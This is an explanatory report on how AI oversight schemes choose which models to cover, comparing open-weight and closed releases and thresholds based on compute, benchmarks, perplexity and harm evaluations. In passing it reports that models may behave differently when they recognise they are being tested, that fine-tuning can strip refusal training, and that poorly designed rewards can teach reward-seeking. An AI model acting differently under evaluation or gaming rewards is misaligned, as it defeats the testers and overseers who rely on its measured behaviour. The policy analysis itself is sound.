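# How AI Oversight Schemes Cover Open-Weight and Closed Models by Capability

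## Open-weight models, closed models and what it means to be covered

AI oversight schemes are the laws, codes and voluntary programmes that governments and other outside bodies use to check what AI models can do and how their developers handle the risks. Each scheme must specify which models it applies to, known as its covered models. Most AI models are far too weak to help anyone break into a power grid or make a pathogen, so many schemes apply their duties only to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

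Models also differ in how they reach users. Some developers keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it, while others publish the model for anyone to download. People disagree about whether an oversight scheme should treat the two alike. The disagreement sharpened in August 2026, when the US government completed the terms of a voluntary pre-release review of powerful models. Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the terms would exempt American models that anyone can download (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026).

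### What a download allows

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that runs them. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Most of the expense goes into getting the weights right. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits on an external hard drive from an ordinary shop. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the general word for such numbers) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) on the day the weights were released.

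With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or its partners. Users send requests through an app, or from a program through an interface called an API. The developer's computers run the model and return the answer. Because every request passes through its machines, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, limit how much an account uses, close the account, or quickly replace the model for everyone.

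Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no such intermediary. They can run it in private, which is a large part of its appeal to, say, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its premises. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples so that the weights change. Downstream developers, the people and firms who build on a model another organisation trained, use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded the model can pass it on, altered or unaltered, to whomever they like.

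That last ability makes release permanent. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Their framework deserves attention partly because Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced it with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of very capable models.

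The distinction between open-weight and closed models is slightly blurred in practice. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune models through an API, so customers can get an adapted model without ever holding the weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a model from access to it, since weights are of little use to someone without the computing power and skill to run them. Few people own machines that could run Kimi K3, but they can pay a provider to run it for them. Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. To the customer, this looks just like using a closed model, but when another company runs the service, Moonshot has no log of the requests and no customer account it could close.

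### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Most downloadable models are not open source, although journalists and companies often call them that. Their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI, under which anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private where the law prevents sharing, as with medical records.

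Few well-known models meet this standard. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The industry body OpenUK says in *AI Openness* that the meaning of open source in AI is unresolved and that the definition did not gain support. It also observes that people have switched to the term "open weight".

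The distinction between open-source and open-weight models matters for oversight mainly because of licences. An open-source licence cannot forbid particular uses, so a model whose terms prohibit hacking is not open source. Most popular models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences. Some laws also treat open-source models more leniently, and a downloadable model with a restrictive licence may not qualify for this treatment. However, a licence does little to prevent misuse, because it is unlikely to stop someone who already intends to commit a crime, and the weights work equally well under any terms.

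### The range of release

Developers can choose from several levels of access between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. At the most closed level, only the developer's own staff use the model. Outsiders seldom hear much about such models; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Google's Flamingo, now an old model, as its example. At the next level, the developer also gives access to selected partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in that article at building attacks, is available at this level. At the level after that, the public can pay to use a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude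 Opus 5.

Open-weight models can be downloaded, under licences that differ in how much they restrict use. Kimi K3 has a restrictive licence. A company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai, is available under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A few developers also publish data and code with the weights, as with OLMo.

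A model can move along this range quickly. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced its larger model, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access under a tiered programme, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under its own licence, which has a condition with a 10 billion threshold. According to noze's review of the release, *GLM-5.3*, the terms work much like MIT for a company below that threshold. For those two weeks GLM-5.3 was, to outsiders, a closed model with a set opening date. A scheme that sorts models into open and closed therefore needs to specify when it classifies them and how it treats developers who announce one thing and later do another.

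### Coverage, duties and who must carry them out

People arguing about open-weight models often conflate three questions: whether a scheme covers a model, what duties follow if it does, and who must perform them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that good definitions should make clear what a regulation applies to, which actor is responsible, and how modifying a model triggers obligations. When definitions leave these points unclear, the regulation assigns some duties to the wrong party and others to no one.

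The European Union's AI Act shows why coverage and duties need separate treatment. The Act covers general-purpose models under open-source licences but excuses their developers from some duties, such as supplying certain documentation. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that developers lose this relief if the model counts as posing systemic risk. An open-source model in Europe can thus be covered with either fewer duties than a closed one or the same duties. Under the US review, by contrast, an exempt model is reportedly not covered at all.

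Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties have handled the same weights. Suppose one company trains and publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it for security work, and a third rents out the result. The first company is the only one that could have tested the original model before its release, but it could not comply with a law requiring it to filter customers' requests, because only the third company can do that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats responsibility for harm as unsettled when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

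Much of the disagreement about "the same rule for open and closed models" comes from not specifying what the rule would require. People who want open-weight models covered may only want a test before release, which any developer can do. Opponents may take coverage to include a duty to monitor users, which would amount to a ban because no developer can monitor copies running on other people's machines.

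### Voluntary, binding and in between

A developer that ignores a binding scheme, such as the EU's AI Act, breaks the law. A voluntary scheme is one a developer may lawfully decline to join, though many voluntary schemes leave little freedom in practice. For example, signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

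No statute compels a developer to submit a model to the US review, but industry executives told the Journal that bypassing it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Ramkumar describes the arrangement ambiguously, writing that makers of the strongest closed models "would have to voluntarily submit" them.

Coverage matters even when testing is voluntary, because the pressure to take part falls on the companies the government expects to participate. A developer whose model falls outside the scheme can skip the test without comment, but it also has no official result to point to if something later goes wrong.

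### Two models with the same score

In the CyberGym test, a model reads software source code, looks for security flaws and confirms each one by triggering an error. In Z.ai's own runs from August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, but an organisation must register with Anthropic to use Claude Mythos 5.

The tie does not extend to every kind of hacking. On ExploitBench, which measures attempts to attack hardened software, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so a scheme that used this test to set its threshold could easily cover one and miss the other. Ties have also appeared in outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, ran an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus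 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months before it.

The case for applying the same rule to two such models starts from their capability. If a certain level of hacking skill is dangerous enough to justify a test, it is hard to see why a developer should be excused from it for planning to give the model away, especially since release cannot be undone. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. It rejected a ban on open-weight models and wants the tests to establish whether open weights add risk, rather than having the rules assume an answer. Anthropic has an interest here because it sells closed models, and labs like it stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed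 out.

People who answer no have opposite reasons. Some think equal treatment would be too lenient on the downloadable model. Tse and colleagues argue that a hosted model can fairly be judged with its provider's monitoring and filters in place, whereas a downloadable one has to be judged by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make of it. On that view, an open-weight model poses more risk than a closed model with the same score, so the threshold for open-weight models may need to be lower. Tests designed for closed models may also miss important risks of open-weight ones. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one whose evaluations met all four of the standards they propose for such releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models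 is Key to Global AI Safety*, likewise expects open-weight models to need their own safety regime, though he wants America to build more of them.

Others fear that equal treatment would be too harsh. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published. But it warns against premature restrictions, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that restrictions could stifle competition or push development overseas. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, has described the competitive worry more bluntly as regulatory capture, in which rules written in the name of safety make it harder for smaller rivals to release models at all.

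## How a rule measures capability and where the line falls

A rule that covers all "sufficiently capable" models needs a way to tell which models those are. The split hacking results of GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 show that the choice of method matters a great deal. Capability has no natural unit, so rule writers either measure something that correlates with it or ask an official to judge. They mostly draw the line in one of five ways.

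| Basis of the line | What it measures | Who measures it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | The developer, though outsiders can sometimes estimate it | Before or during training |
| Benchmark score | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | The developer or an outside tester | After training |
| Comparison with other models | Distance from the best existing model | Whoever keeps the list of reference models | At release, and again as other models improve |
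| Help towards a specific harm | How much the model would help an attacker | Specialist testers, often in government | After training, ideally before release |
| Designation | An official's judgement of all the evidence | A regulator | At any time |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

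C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

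N can be much smaller than the advertised size of a model. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of the network work on any one token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much. For GLM-5, a newer model released in February 2026, Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.8 × 10²⁴.

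Both models fall below the 10²⁵ line in the EU's AI Act and far below the 10²⁶ line in the California and New York laws. The formula leaves out any training after the main run, but that training would have to more than triple K2's total to put the model over the EU line.

Outsiders can check an open-weight model's parameter count (N) by inspecting its files, but they have to trust the developer about the amount of training data (D). For a closed model, they usually know neither. Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, how fast the chips ran and for how long, if the developer discloses those figures.

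### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They said that more compute generally produces a more capable model, and that a developer can calculate the amount before training starts. They also argued that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below one normally ends up with a worse model, and that small firms avoid the burden because they can't afford enough compute to cross one. They wanted to use compute to select models for closer testing, but opposed using it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

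Hooker was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Developments since then support much of Hooker's criticism. Developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. An online post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a sixtyfold annual fall, which would shorten that to seven months. One commenter objected that this result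 depends on including models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even at the slower rate, a fixed compute threshold would become outdated faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a weaker model, called the student, to imitate answers written by a stronger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek used R1, the model it released in January 2025, to produce about 800,000 training examples for a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The student scored 72.6% on a competition maths test. The same Qwen model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it at length without a teacher.

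The student needed little compute of its own because DeepSeek had already used a lot to train the teacher. A rule that leaves out the teacher's compute can miss capable students, but one that adds it to every student's total will cover a great many small, harmless models.

Developers now also rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. A rule can count the compute used in this stage, but C = 6ND leaves it out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, though the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other.

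Reasoning models use extra computation when they answer because they write out long reasoning first. Users can let them work longer, or have them try many answers and keep the best. On many tests, a hundredfold increase in this computation has raised scores from about 20% to about 80%. None of this computation is included in a model's training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI comes from larger pretraining runs (the main run, on huge amounts of text), just as companies were turning to other methods.

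In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the company's disclosures.

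Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the line for large developers should drop to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the higher and lower lines. In October, David Sacks objected to a draft bill with the lower figure, which he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups far from the frontier, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

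Both complaints could be right, because more start-ups will be able to afford 10²⁵ FLOP as chips get cheaper, while the most efficient labs will build stronger models with less compute. The lower threshold would still not cover Kimi K2 and GLM-5.

A first filter should catch too many models rather than too few, because a later test can clear the harmless ones but will never reach dangerous ones that the filter missed. So a low compute line makes sense if crossing it leads only to an inexpensive test, and much less sense if it immediately brings heavy duties. Heim and Koessler are right that compute can be known earlier than the alternatives, and a regulator has little else with which to assess a model before training starts.

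### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. A rule could cover every model that scores above, say, 80%. This comes closer to measuring ability than counting operations does, but a fixed cutoff soon stops separating strong models from ordinary ones.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose toward the maximum, as usually happens with benchmarks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% by answering correctly. A threshold of 85% would have identified frontier models in 2023 but been of little use to regulators two years later.

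Harder tests postpone the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for tasks that AI agents can complete in half their attempts. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year, and models would pass a line set at twice the current best in less than four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

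How a test is scored can matter as much as which tasks it includes. KIberblick reports that the best agents on SWE-CoWork, a test of AI coding agents, passed almost two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. A rule with a 50% threshold would cover these agents if it counted checks passed, but exempt them if it counted tasks fully solved.

Even a good benchmark does little more than rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that a small increase in score could reflect a very large gain in real ability or almost none. A ten-point difference near the top of a test may matter far more than the same difference near the bottom.

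Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to try to solve some of these problems. Its method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks, and a hard new benchmark can replace an old one without restarting the scale.

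The result comes with a margin of error. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law drew its line at 155, nobody could be confident which side the model was on. A regulator would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as covering any model whose range reaches the line.

### Comparison with the best existing models

A relative threshold covers models that match or come close to a reference point, such as the best closed or open-weight model. The US pre-release review uses such a threshold, based on the "state of the art". The threshold moves as models improve, so legislators don't have to keep updating a number.

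A rule that sets its line relative to the best models must specify which models count as the reference. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's own version of the Epoch index, and an unreleased internal model scored 186.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. A rule that covered only models equal to the best would exempt GPT-6.2 Astra, which is plainly a frontier model, so any workable rule needs a margin below the top. If internal models count too, where the line falls depends on facts that perhaps only their developers know.

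A line set relative to the best current models can also miss dangerous ones, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when another developer releases a better model. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by some months, so a line drawn close to the best closed model will often exclude them, even if they are dangerous.

Comparing a new model with the best open-weight model picks out releases that may add marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already create with existing models and tools. But developers could get around this comparison by releasing a series of slightly better models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 and a rule requires tests only for models that score more than 5 points higher. Developers could release open-weight models scoring 104, 108 and then 112 without testing any of them, because each would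 become the new baseline. Measuring from a fixed baseline would prevent this, but the threshold would no longer rise as open-weight models improve.

### Evidence of help towards a specific harm

Under a harm-based threshold, duties begin once there is evidence that a model would substantially help someone cause a particular harm, such as a disease outbreak or an attack on a power grid. This type of threshold most closely matches the purpose of having a rule. For example, a model that excels at law but performs poorly at biology wouldn't trigger a rule about pathogens.

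The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial. Researchers randomly split volunteers into a group that can use the model and a group that has only the internet. Both groups attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one, and the researchers compare their performance. Hacking is easier to test because testers can let the model attack a test system they built. Developers run many of these tests, but governments hold classified knowledge that helps them judge the results.

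These trials are slow and expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Someone also has to decide how much help is too much. If a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step from 5% to 10%, a regulator can call this either a doubling or a small change.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated. Testing also misses any danger that testers don't think to look for.

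### Designation by an authority

An authority can also name the models it considers risky enough to cover. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Officials can consider several kinds of evidence, including how many people use the model, and they can cover models that fall outside the other measures without waiting for a new law.

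Developers, however, find designation hard to predict because it depends on an official's judgment, whereas they can calculate their compute before they spend the money. The authority also needs staff who understand the models, and it will face lobbying over each decision.

Open weights make the timing harder. The best evidence of what a model can do often appears after release, when thousands of people have tried it. An official can still impose duties on the developer at that point, but other people already have copies of the weights.

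### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another way to measure progress is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Suppose the text has three tokens. As the model predicts each one in turn, it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at every step would have the same perplexity, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. Lower is better for both.

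OpenAI's published losses for its own models, measured on its internal code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. According to KIberblick, Pachocki associates these seemingly small drops with new abilities: fluent conversation at GPT-3.5's level, the first useful step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's, and solutions to open maths problems at 0.76. He expects more field-changing abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones and thinks perhaps nobody tests for them today.

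The main attraction of perplexity is that it can give warning of dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't saturate the way ordinary benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it straight after pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes the model more capable.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a specified milestone. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay gives neither a first limit nor a start date. The limits are meant to control the pace of development, but a regulator could also use them to decide which models to cover.

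Pachocki himself acknowledges several weaknesses, including that labs measure loss on different data. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, but an outsider can't tell from these figures which model is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently.

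In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They worry more about developers gaming the measure. A developer could train an excellent model that never produces the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. It also isn't always clear what counts as a trick, because a company may have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

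Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to basing limits on it. The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also noted. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, makes the problem worse:

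| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A line at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz similarly points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, but their pretraining differed little.

The second drawback of loss in Kaplan's reply is that developers can game it. Customers don't choose a model by its loss, so a developer can make the loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing how it ends the pretraining run. To lower its score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

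Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push labs towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. He cites four recent Claude models that went through similar later training. Their measured misbehaviour fell as the underlying model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak support for a general claim because the models all come from one company and Fable 5.2's greater awareness of tests could explain part of its good result.

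Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after training, including a broad capability index. Larsen and colleagues accept that a limit on perplexity alone would be incomplete, but would still welcome one because developers could improve it over time. Kaplan's first objection is hard to answer when the limit decides which models a rule covers, because a threshold that exempts o3 and covers GPT-4.5 doesn't separate models by capability.

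When a model's weights are open, anyone can calculate its perplexity on a secret text of their own, without relying on the developer's figures. However, some developers publish only a version that has been through later training, which changes how the model predicts ordinary text and makes the comparison unreliable. Outsiders also can't make the measurement until the weights are published, which is too late for a scheme meant to test models before release.

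### Testing a model that others will change

A developer normally tests the model it is about to release. This is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer controls later versions and can test each one. An open-weight model may score higher after release, since others can fine-tune it, give it better tools, distil answers from a newer model into it, or let it work longer on each problem. Tse and colleagues therefore hold that the score that matters for a threshold is the highest the model could reach after later modification.

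Further training after release could make a model much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. If Anthropic had published the first model's weights and someone else could have repeated its later work, a test at release would have understated the model's potential by about ten points. That is probably near the upper end of what outsiders could have achieved at the time, since few had Anthropic's skill or its thousands of reinforcement learning exercises. But the cost of such work falls as methods spread, and published weights remain available for others to train further.

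Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying to make the model more dangerous. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested the result. Such testing requires deep access, which outside testers don't always get. A 2024 post about the launch of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the UK institute had received only "maximally shallow access" to that model, and warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find abilities the testers had missed. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Shallow testing is especially inadequate for an open-weight model, because every user will get deeper access than the testers had.

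The answer also depends on who the testers assume will modify the model. A hobbyist with one rented machine can remove refusals but can't run months of reinforcement learning. A government could do far more, but it could probably train a dangerous model without help. The most relevant attacker is somewhere in between, such as a criminal group with good engineers and a few million dollars. If a rule doesn't specify the attacker, each developer can choose whichever one suits it.

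Regulators could instead allow for later gains by setting a lower line for open-weight models. If they were worried about abilities that appear at a score of 150, and expected outsiders to add up to 10 points, they would start testing open-weight models at 140. If the margin is too small, the rule will miss models that others later make dangerous, and if it is too large, it will burden developers whose models nobody could improve that much. The right margin also grows the longer a model stays available, because outsiders will have better methods for improving it.

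## Voluntary schemes: the US pre-release review and the international pledges

The US pre-release review combines several of these ways of deciding which models to cover. President Trump's executive order calls for a benchmark and has an official designate models based on it. His officials' later framework reportedly compares models with the state of the art. The order is public, but the White House has not published the framework, so the public knows about the exemption for open models only from news reports that rely on unnamed sources.

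### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of its text, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), concerns defence against hacking. It directs agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. This aim explains much about the review, because if a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws, defenders benefit from using it before attackers can.

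Section 3 sets up the review itself, which has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
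3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so under the order's terms a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training their models on it, but they also can't work out in advance where a model will fall, as they could with a compute threshold. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

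The order sets no numerical threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order* that it also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA is well placed to judge what would help a serious attacker, but it is not used to explaining its decisions to the public.

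Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe it as a period before public release. The order doesn't specify how long those partners will have the model before the public does, so a model could reach the public well over 30 days after the government first received it. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

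This sequence suits a closed model because its developer can give access to the government first, then to partners, then to everyone else. An open-weight developer can follow it only by running the model as a closed service before publishing the weights, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

The order does not mention open weights or open-source models, so a covered frontier model could be open or closed. The officials who designed the framework therefore added the exemption themselves, and they could presumably remove it without a new presidential order.

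Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Those words fit the posting of weights at least as well as the launch of a hosted service. The clause only stops officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have under other laws, and adds that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

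### What reporters have learned about the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the terms with a larger group of companies, and accounts of the meeting appeared within hours.

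Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the definition, under which a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Ramkumar gives a narrower version, in which the relevant capabilities are cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. The two accounts may describe the same test, since the order provides for no other benchmark. But if Axios' wording is complete, officials might also be able to cover a model for its knowledge of biology.

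The vagueness affects even the largest companies. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to work with the administration, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to. They also expected developers and the White House to disagree about which models were state of the art.

According to Axios' sources, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for the company's own employees. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, not early versions.

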